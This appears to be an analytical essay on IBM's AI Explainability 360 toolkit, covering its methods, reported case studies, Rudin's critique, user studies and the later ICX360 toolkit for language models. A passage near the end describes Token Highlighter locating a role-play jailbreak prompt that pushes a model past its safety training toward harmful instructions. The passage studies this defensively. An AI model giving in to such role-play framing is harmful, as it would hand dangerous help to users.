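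Pertinent negatives can only add or increase features, which is a serious restriction for a borrower. In the toolkit's credit example, the model would have approved one refused applicant if the risk estimate had been 81 instead of 65, the average credit history 66 months instead of 52, and the number of satisfactory accounts about 21 instead of 17. The applicant's revolving debt was 57% of the limit, but CEM could not include paying it down among the changes, because that would lower a feature. The changes it did include are hard to act on, since nobody can raise their own risk estimate directly and a longer credit history takes time.

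The toolkit's version of CEM also needs access to the inside of the model, so at this bank it can explain the neural network but not the business rules around it. Bob could make every change CEM suggests and still fail one of those rules.

The tree also doesn't separate Bob's two questions. Arya and colleagues placed LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction, at the same endpoint as CEM. LIME might attribute Bob's refusal mainly to his age, which explains the refusal but gives him nothing he can change. In 2019 the toolkit had only contrastive methods at this endpoint, so users did not have to choose between the two kinds, but by 2021 it had added both LIME and SHAP.

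### A simpler model for the executive

A bank executive cares less about Alice or Bob than about whether the model generally relies on sensible factors. Since the bank already uses the model, the executive needs a global, post-hoc explanation from a surrogate model, which ProfWeight provides.

ProfWeight starts with an accurate neural network and a simple model, such as a small decision tree. It attaches small classifiers, called probes, to the network's inner layers and, for each training case, records the probability each probe gives the correct label. As Luss explained it, the average of these probabilities becomes that case's weight. If four probes give the correct label 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9, the case gets a weight of 0.75. A case with 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 gets 0.2. The simple model then trains on the weighted cases, so its limited capacity goes mainly to the easier ones rather than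 to those that are hard even for the network.

*Improving Simple Models with Confidence Profiles* (2018), which introduced ProfWeight, tested the method on photographs and chip-manufacturing data. ProfWeight made simple models more accurate than ordinary training did, and more accurate than distillation, in which a small model learns from a large model's outputs. But a more accurate simple model is not necessarily a good stand-in for the network. ProfWeight uses the network to weight each training case, and the simple model still learns the true labels. The simple model could therefore make decisions differently from the network, and the executive would then be reading about a model the bank does not use.

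Arya and colleagues suggested an alternative that fits the purpose better: train BRCG on the existing model's predictions, so that its rules describe what that model does. BRCG stands for Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation, and it produces rules of the same OR-of-ANDs kind that Varshney had worked on in 2016. Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018), in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, gave an example that labels a borrower high-risk if

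(accounts < 5) OR (accounts ≥ 7 AND debt > $1,000)

Each clause costs one point plus one for every condition in it, so this rule costs 2 + 3 = 5. The user sets a maximum cost, C, and the program looks for the rule within that limit that minimises

(risky borrowers that no clause catches) + (wrong catches of safe borrowers)

A safe borrower who satisfies two clauses counts as two errors, because both clauses would have to be removed to classify the borrower correctly. A higher C allows a longer rule, which may make fewer errors.

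With 100 yes-or-no features there are about 10³⁰ possible clauses, far too many to list, so column generation starts with a handful. The program finds the best combination of those, solves a second problem to find a missing clause that would improve it, adds that clause and repeats. For small data sets, it can prove that no better rule exists within the limit.

Dash and colleagues tested BRCG on 15 data sets against three earlier methods, two of them by Varshney and his co-authors. BRCG was the most accurate at every level of complexity on seven data sets, while none of the others achieved this on more than two. RIPPER, the older rule learner, was about as accurate overall but often needed longer rules. On a bank's marketing data, BRCG was 90.0% accurate with an average complexity of 9.9, while RIPPER was 89.9% accurate with an average complexity of 56.4. Simpler rules sometimes meant lower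 accuracy. On heart disease data, BRCG reached 78.9% and a random forest 82.5%.

This version depends on expensive optimisation software, so the toolkit does not include it. Arya and colleagues wrote a "light" version that searches less thoroughly and replaces the limit C with a penalty for each clause and each condition. If both penalties are 0.001, a clause with two conditions has a total penalty of 0.003, so the program adds the clause only if that removes more than three errors per thousand cases. The light version did worse on average than the original but better than the three earlier methods.

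GLRM, the toolkit's other directly interpretable method, gives each rule a weight and adds them up. Arya and colleagues questioned how readable a model with tens of rules is, so they added plots that summarise the rules that have only one condition. In the web demo, the data scientist gets an explanation from GLRM and the customer gets one from CEM. But GLRM makes its own predictions, while CEM explains those of a neural network. If GLRM and the neural network disagree about an applicant, the data scientist's explanation won't help anyone understand why the customer was refused.

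### Scoring an explanation

Arya and colleagues called human evaluation the gold standard, and offered their two metrics as substitutes for it. The Faithfulness metric tests whether the features that an explanation ranks as important really matter to the model. It replaces one feature at a time with a neutral "base value", records the model's confidence in its original prediction, and restores the feature before moving on to the next. The score is

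φ = −ρ(θ, p)

where θ lists the importances, p lists the confidences after each replacement, and ρ is the correlation between them. Removing an important feature should reduce confidence the most, so a good explanation produces a negative correlation and a positive score.

Suppose an explanation of Bob's refusal gives his debts an importance of 0.6, his late payments 0.3 and his income 0.1. If the model's confidence falls to 0.4 without the debts, 0.7 without the late payments and 0.9 without the income, the score is a perfect 1. If the confidences are instead 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the score is about −0.97.

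Confidences of 0.94, 0.97 and 0.99 would also score 1, even though none of the three features makes much difference to the model, because correlation measures whether the confidences follow the right pattern and ignores how far they fall. Like the removal test that Shanklin and colleagues examined, the metric also works poorly when either of two features would have been enough for a refusal. The user also has to choose the base value. A black pixel is a natural choice for an image, but a debt of zero counts in a borrower's favor and so can't stand for missing information.

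The second metric, Monotonicity, starts with every feature at its base value and then restores those that support the prediction, from least to most important. The model's confidence should rise at each step if the features act independently.

Both metrics need a number for each feature, so neither can score a reason from TED, such as "insufficient salary". They don't apply to the executive's global explanations either. Bob's explanation fits the metrics best of those in the bank example, because the toolkit converts CEM's output into feature importances.

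### A data set that includes reasons

Arya and colleagues generated 10,000 fictional employees to give TED training data that includes reasons. They labelled each employee by whether the company risked losing them. Varshney had co-written a paper on this problem in 2012.

Each employee has eight features, including job, performance rating, time in the position and how competitive the salary is. In place of a human resources specialist, Arya and colleagues wrote 25 rules based on common reasons for leaving, such as a long wait for promotion or a disappointing evaluation. The rules determine the label, and the number of the rule that applies is the reason. Users can change the rules or generate more employees.

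The data set illustrates an advantage of TED's reasons over lists of features. Competitive pay depends on the employee's organisation, position and length of service, so covering it takes several rules, but the employee's manager can receive the single reason "not being paid competitively". However, the data set has the same limitation as Hind and colleagues' HELOC test, because rules produce both the labels and the reasons.

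### Roles and needs

The tree partly avoids the coarseness that *Beyond Expertise and Roles* criticised in role-based schemes, because its choices concern the explanation, not the person's job. A loan officer who wants to understand the whole model can take the global branch. The bank example and the web demo introduce roles by giving each persona one typical need. The bank example doesn't cover an officer who suspects the model is biased, or an applicant who is a data scientist and wants every detail.

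Regulators are one of Hind and colleagues' four groups, but they appear in neither the bank example nor the demo. According to the toolkit paper's introduction, a regulator would want to understand the system as a whole, which points to the global branch. Short rules could show that a model uses race directly, but they might not show that it uses postcode as a proxy for race. Hind and colleagues' comments suggest that a regulator might want to check how well the training data represent different groups. The natural choice would then be "data" followed by "distributions", but that branch is one of the empty ones.

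Arya and colleagues did not claim that their taxonomy was perfect or complete, and they welcomed methods that do not fit it. They also acknowledged that their bank story shows consumers using the tree themselves, though a data scientist would more commonly choose for them. Few loan applicants know what "post-hoc" means, although the toolkit's website has a glossary. In practice, Bob's explanation depends on what a data scientist thinks he needs, and the toolkit paper reports no test of how often data scientists using the tree would judge that correctly.

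## AI Explainability 360 in use: reported results and independent evidence

Two years after the release of AI Explainability 360 (AIX360), Arya and the toolkit's nineteen other authors reviewed how it had been used. They described work with a chip maker, an IT division, a financial institution and a regulator, and an entry in a credit-scoring contest. They were evaluating their own toolkit, and their figures are hard to check because they named none of the four clients. None of the five cases used TED.

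### A chip maker and an IT division

The chip maker used a model to estimate chip quality during etching, because the standard measuring tools cost millions of dollars and can take days. Its engineers wanted a small decision tree that they could read comfortably and use to improve the process. Arya and colleagues used ProfWeight to transfer information from an accurate neural network to a tree, and the tree's performance rose by about 13% (they don't say whether these are percentage points). The most important features were certain pressures and acid concentrations, and the time since the last cleaning. An engineer began to control some of these more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%. Arya and colleagues noted that a 1% rise in yield can save billions of dollars in this industry.

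ProfWeight suits these engineers better than it suited the executive in the toolkit's bank example, because they didn't need the tree to make predictions the same way as the neural network. The rise in good wafers is also the only result in the review that measures a change outside the model. However, something else may have raised the yield, since a feature can help predict quality without affecting it, and Arya and colleagues mention no production line left unchanged for comparison. The work may also predate the toolkit, because the 2018 paper on ProfWeight already used chip-manufacturing data.

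The IT division had a model that sorted customer complaints into a few hundred categories with close to 95% accuracy, but people distrusted it because nobody could explain its mistakes. A team tried CEM, the contrastive method. Experts judged about 80% of its explanations of misclassified complaints reasonable, compared with 40% for an earlier method that resembled LIME. The corporation then built CEM into its platform for managing cloud services.

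This case at least compares two methods, but Arya and colleagues don't say how many experts or explanations there were, or whether the experts knew which method had produced each explanation. "Reasonable" is a judgement of how an explanation sounds. CEM partly guards against explanations that merely sound right, because it tests its changes on the model. The experts added that in most cases the explanations showed the mistake to be acceptable, and that this helped them to trust the system. That trust is useful if the mistakes are harmless, but a complaint in the wrong category may still reach the wrong department, even if the error is understandable.

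### Four questions and a regulator

A large financial institution asked Arya and colleagues to train the data scientists in its new "center of excellence". The team prepared test cases with tables, images and text, and asked four questions about each model:

| Question | Methods in the toolkit |
|---|---|
| Which features generally matter most to the model? | BRCG, GLRM, ProfWeight |
| Which features drove this decision? | LIME, SHAP |
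| Which features could change slightly and alter the decision? | CEM, CEM-MAF |
| Do similar inputs get the same decision? | ProtoDash |

The second and third questions separate why the bank refused Bob from what he could do about it, which the toolkit's decision tree combines. Arya and colleagues took the match between questions and methods as a sign that the toolkit meets real needs. But they also learned that the toolkit had inspired some of the questions, so this evidence is partly circular. The data scientists gained new expertise, but Arya and colleagues don't report whether the data scientists changed or rejected any model as a result.

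The regulator's staff wanted to know how to update their rules on explaining models. According to Arya and colleagues, lenders often don't use more accurate models because of existing rules, though these models would help them avoid bad loans. The staff hoped that some of the toolkit's methods could support new rules, but the review does not report an outcome.

### The FICO contest

Only one of the five cases, an entry in FICO's 2018 contest, was scored by an outside body. Entrants had to predict repayment in the HELOC dataset and supply local and global explanations. The IBM team entered the two BRCG rules that Hind and colleagues also used to generate reasons for TED. The rules predicted repayment correctly for 72% of borrowers, compared with roughly 74% for the best model of any kind.

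FICO showed the explanations to data scientists who knew the field, hid the model's predictions, and asked them to work out what the model would predict. Their accuracy made up 70% of an entry's score and the time they took made up 30%. The two rules got the highest score and won first place.

Applying two short rules correctly gives the model's answer quickly and every time, whereas someone who sees only a list of influential features has to guess how the model combines them. The contest therefore rewarded what Lipton calls simulatability. It did not test whether the data scientists would have made better loans or noticed a bad rule, and a perfect score would have included agreeing with the model about the 28% of borrowers it got wrong. FICO didn't disclose the scores, so the margin of victory is unknown. Arya and colleagues concluded that human decision makers may prefer directly interpretable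 models, especially under time pressure, but the contest scored accuracy and speed and did not measure preference.

The win is stronger evidence for BRCG than for AIX360, because it came a year before the toolkit's release and the toolkit contains only BRCG's less accurate light version.

### Rudin's case against post-hoc explanation

Cynthia Rudin, who had spoken at the 2018 workshop, published *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* in 2019, the year IBM released the toolkit. She called for interpretable models instead of explanations of black-box ones. Her objection, as Kaur, Nori and colleagues summarise it in *Interpreting Interpretability*, is that post-hoc explanations may not faithfully represent the model's behaviour. Varshney and Alemzadeh had said much the same about safety in 2016.

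If a post-hoc method gives faithful reasons to nine out of ten refused applicants, the tenth gets a false reason and cannot tell. If the bank uses a readable model instead, all ten can check their refusals against the model itself. A lender that followed Rudin's advice would choose BRCG or GLRM and have little use for CEM, LIME or SHAP. TED is harder to classify, because its reasons are not post-hoc but can still be unfaithful in the way that worried Rudin.

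On the FICO data, the readable model was two percentage points less accurate than the black box, which means about 200 more wrong predictions in 10,000 applications. This loss of accuracy seems acceptable for a lending decision that an applicant may want to contest, although it falls on the lender and the misjudged borrowers. The loss can be larger on other data sets, as it was for BRCG on the heart disease data.

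### Do readers notice what is wrong?

Rudin's remedy and Varshney's safety argument both depend on people noticing a problem once it is visible. Kaur and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, tested this in 2020 with data scientists, the most likely users of a toolkit like AIX360.

The researchers first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built those problems into a task. Eleven other data scientists each received a data set from the 1994 US census, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and one of two tools. Six used InterpretML's generalised additive models, which are directly interpretable because the model adds up one curve per feature and the user can look at each curve. Five used SHAP, which has been part of AIX360 since version 0.2.0, on a model made of many decision trees. The two models were about equally accurate.

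| Problem | Participants who identified it |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| The same type of employer under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours cut into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| A model trained on 1994 data may not suit the present | 10 of 11 |
| Finding improvements from 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

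The first problem is close to the kind of quirk Varshney had in mind. Kaur and colleagues had changed the age to 38 for a tenth of the high earners, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. The tools could display the jump, and the researchers asked directly how age related to income, yet seven of the eleven participants missed the cause. The problems that most participants caught were ones that general experience would suggest anyway.

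In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, even with a tutorial. Many trusted a tool because it was publicly available and produced charts. Participants also leaned towards deploying a model even after they had noticed something suspicious about it, and even when the researchers had manipulated the explanations to make no sense. Experienced data scientists did this less.

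Eleven people are too few to estimate how often readers miss a given fault, and participants did better with one tool than with the other. But over-trust appeared with both tools, so a readable model did not prevent it. This also matters for the loan applicant, because Arya and colleagues expected data scientists to choose explanations for other consumers, and a data scientist who misreads a chart may pass the mistake on to someone even less able to catch it.

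### Are shorter rules more convincing?

Varshney's rule learners and BRCG all treat shorter rules as more interpretable. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) separated two properties that this assumption combines. One model is more *comprehensible* than another if people make fewer mistakes applying it, and more *plausible* if people are more likely to accept it.

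Fürnkranz and colleagues tested plausibility with 158 pairs of machine-made rules about traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, films and poisonous mushrooms. Each pair had a shorter and a longer rule that covered a similar number of cases. Paid online workers rated which rule seemed more plausible on a five-step scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. The researchers picked subjects that the workers would understand but could not judge reliably, and told them they did not have to check whether the rules were true. Across five experiments, 390 people made nearly 3,000 judgements. The researchers found no evidence of a preference for shorter rules in any of the four subjects, and a weak preference for longer ones in two.

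The content of a rule matters too. They cite an earlier study in which people found it plausible that a city has a high quality of life if it has hosted the Summer Olympics. People gave low ratings to a rule requiring at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000, though both rules predicted well.

This doesn't contradict the FICO result, because the contest measured comprehensibility. Kaur and colleagues describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues that supports both findings. People predicted a model's output more easily when the model had few features, but were no more willing to follow it. Too much transparency even led some people to follow the model when it was wrong, because they were overloaded with information. Penalizing long rules may therefore help a loan officer apply a rule without making her more willing to accept it. But the online workers had no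 expertise and nothing at stake, and an officer who knows lending may judge a rule by whether its conditions make sense.

### The toolkit since 2021

On 9 September 2021, AIX360 had 923 stars (bookmarks by users) on the code-sharing site GitHub, 261 members in its Slack group and 26,218 downloads from PyPI, the main repository of Python packages. IBM had also built it into Cloud Pak for Data, a commercial product. These counts measure interest rather than use, since a download may come from an automated system and a star takes one click.

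Arya and colleagues planned to release version 0.2.2 by December 2021, with four methods from outside researchers. The project's release notes, Trusted-AI's *Releases*, list no version between 0.2.1 and 0.3.0, which came out on 1 July 2023 according to RepositoryStats' *Trusted-AI / AIX360*. None of the papers behind those four methods appears in the list of methods on PyPI's *AI Explainability 360 v0.3.0* page.

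Version 0.3.0 added nine other methods, three of them for time series. Some address gaps in the original toolkit. A new contrastive method could show Bob the most similar past applicant whom the model would have approved. That applicant may have lower debts than Bob, and CEM could not suggest lowering debts. The method also works with any model, so it could take the bank's business rules into account. Interpretable Model Differencing finds rules that describe where two models disagree. It could describe any disagreements between the readable model and the neural network in the toolkit's web demo. The release also included the older rule learner RIPPER.

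In May 2026, version 0.3.0 was still the latest on PyPI. TED runs on Python 3.10, but CEM, ProfWeight and SHAP are listed only for Python 3.6, which Python's developers stopped supporting in 2021. The chip maker's and the IT division's results came from CEM and ProfWeight. According to the PyPI page, users may be unable to install CEM in the same environment as BRCG, so a data scientist who wanted to reproduce the whole bank example would probably need two environments.

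Development has slowed but continues. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / Trusted-AI / AIX360 issue stats* shows two reported issues and four proposed code changes in the year to mid-2025. Interest has held up better. SourcePulse's *AIX360 by Trusted-AI* listed 1,810 stars for the project in November 2026, almost twice the 2021 figure. DepScope's *aix360* page reported 385 downloads a week in April 2026, compared with an average of about 240 in the toolkit's first two years, though the two sources may count downloads differently.

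IBM donated the toolkit to what is now the LF AI & Data Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. LF AI (2020) announced in September of that year that it had accepted the toolkit as an incubation project. LF AI & Data's *AI Explainability 360 Home* still carried the "incubation" label in 2025, but nobody had edited that page for about four years. The Linux Foundation's more current list, *LF AI & Data*, included AIX360 in March 2026 with 139 contributors from 21 organisations, and did not mark it as archived.

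### IBM's toolkit for language models

The methods in AIX360 mostly explain models that output a label or a number. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) introduced In-Context Explainability 360, an open-source toolkit that explains the text a language model generates by pointing to parts of the prompt. Three of the nine authors had worked on AIX360, and a fourth, Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy, had worked on TED. Varshney is not an author but is thanked in the acknowledgements "for supporting the project".

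MExGen, one of the toolkit's three methods, removes parts of the prompt and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. If the model returns only text, MExGen measures how much the new answer differs from the original. It starts with large parts, such as sentences, and breaks only some of them into smaller ones, which reduces the number of calls to the model.

CELL searches for a small edit to the prompt that changes the answer in a chosen way, much as CEM searched for changes to Bob's profile. In one example, a model answered "Airline" when asked for the best way to get from New York to Los Angeles. CELL changed "way to" to "price to", and the answer became "$1,099". CELL ran the edited prompt, so the user can trust that the edit changed the answer. But the edited prompt is a different question, so the example explains little about why the model recommended flying.

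Token Highlighter needs access to the model's internals. It measures how strongly each piece of the prompt affects the probability of a given reply, and can help find the part of a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Wei and colleagues tried it on a prompt in which a warrior who is training recruits asks how to cause physical harm, with "Sure, I'd like to help you with this" as the reply. The method correctly ranked the sentence with the harmful request first, with a score of 0.190, modestly higher than the 0.152 and 0.136 for the two scene-setting sentences.

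Wei and colleagues classify all three methods as local and post-hoc, which leaves them open to Rudin's objection. Rudin's remedy is much harder to apply here, because a bank can replace five hundred trees with two rules but can't replace a model that summarises documents that way. The toolkit does include a faithfulness check, which alters parts of the prompt in order of the importance the explanation assigns them and records how much the output changes.

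AIX360 began from the needs of different consumers, while Wei and colleagues sort their methods by how much access they need to the model and by the size of the pieces of text they explain. They mention a doctor who wants to know the basis of a model's advice before making a diagnosis, but their paper reports no test with doctors or other users. They also suggest extending the toolkit to the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, treating it as extra context. One could then delete a step and see whether the answer changes.
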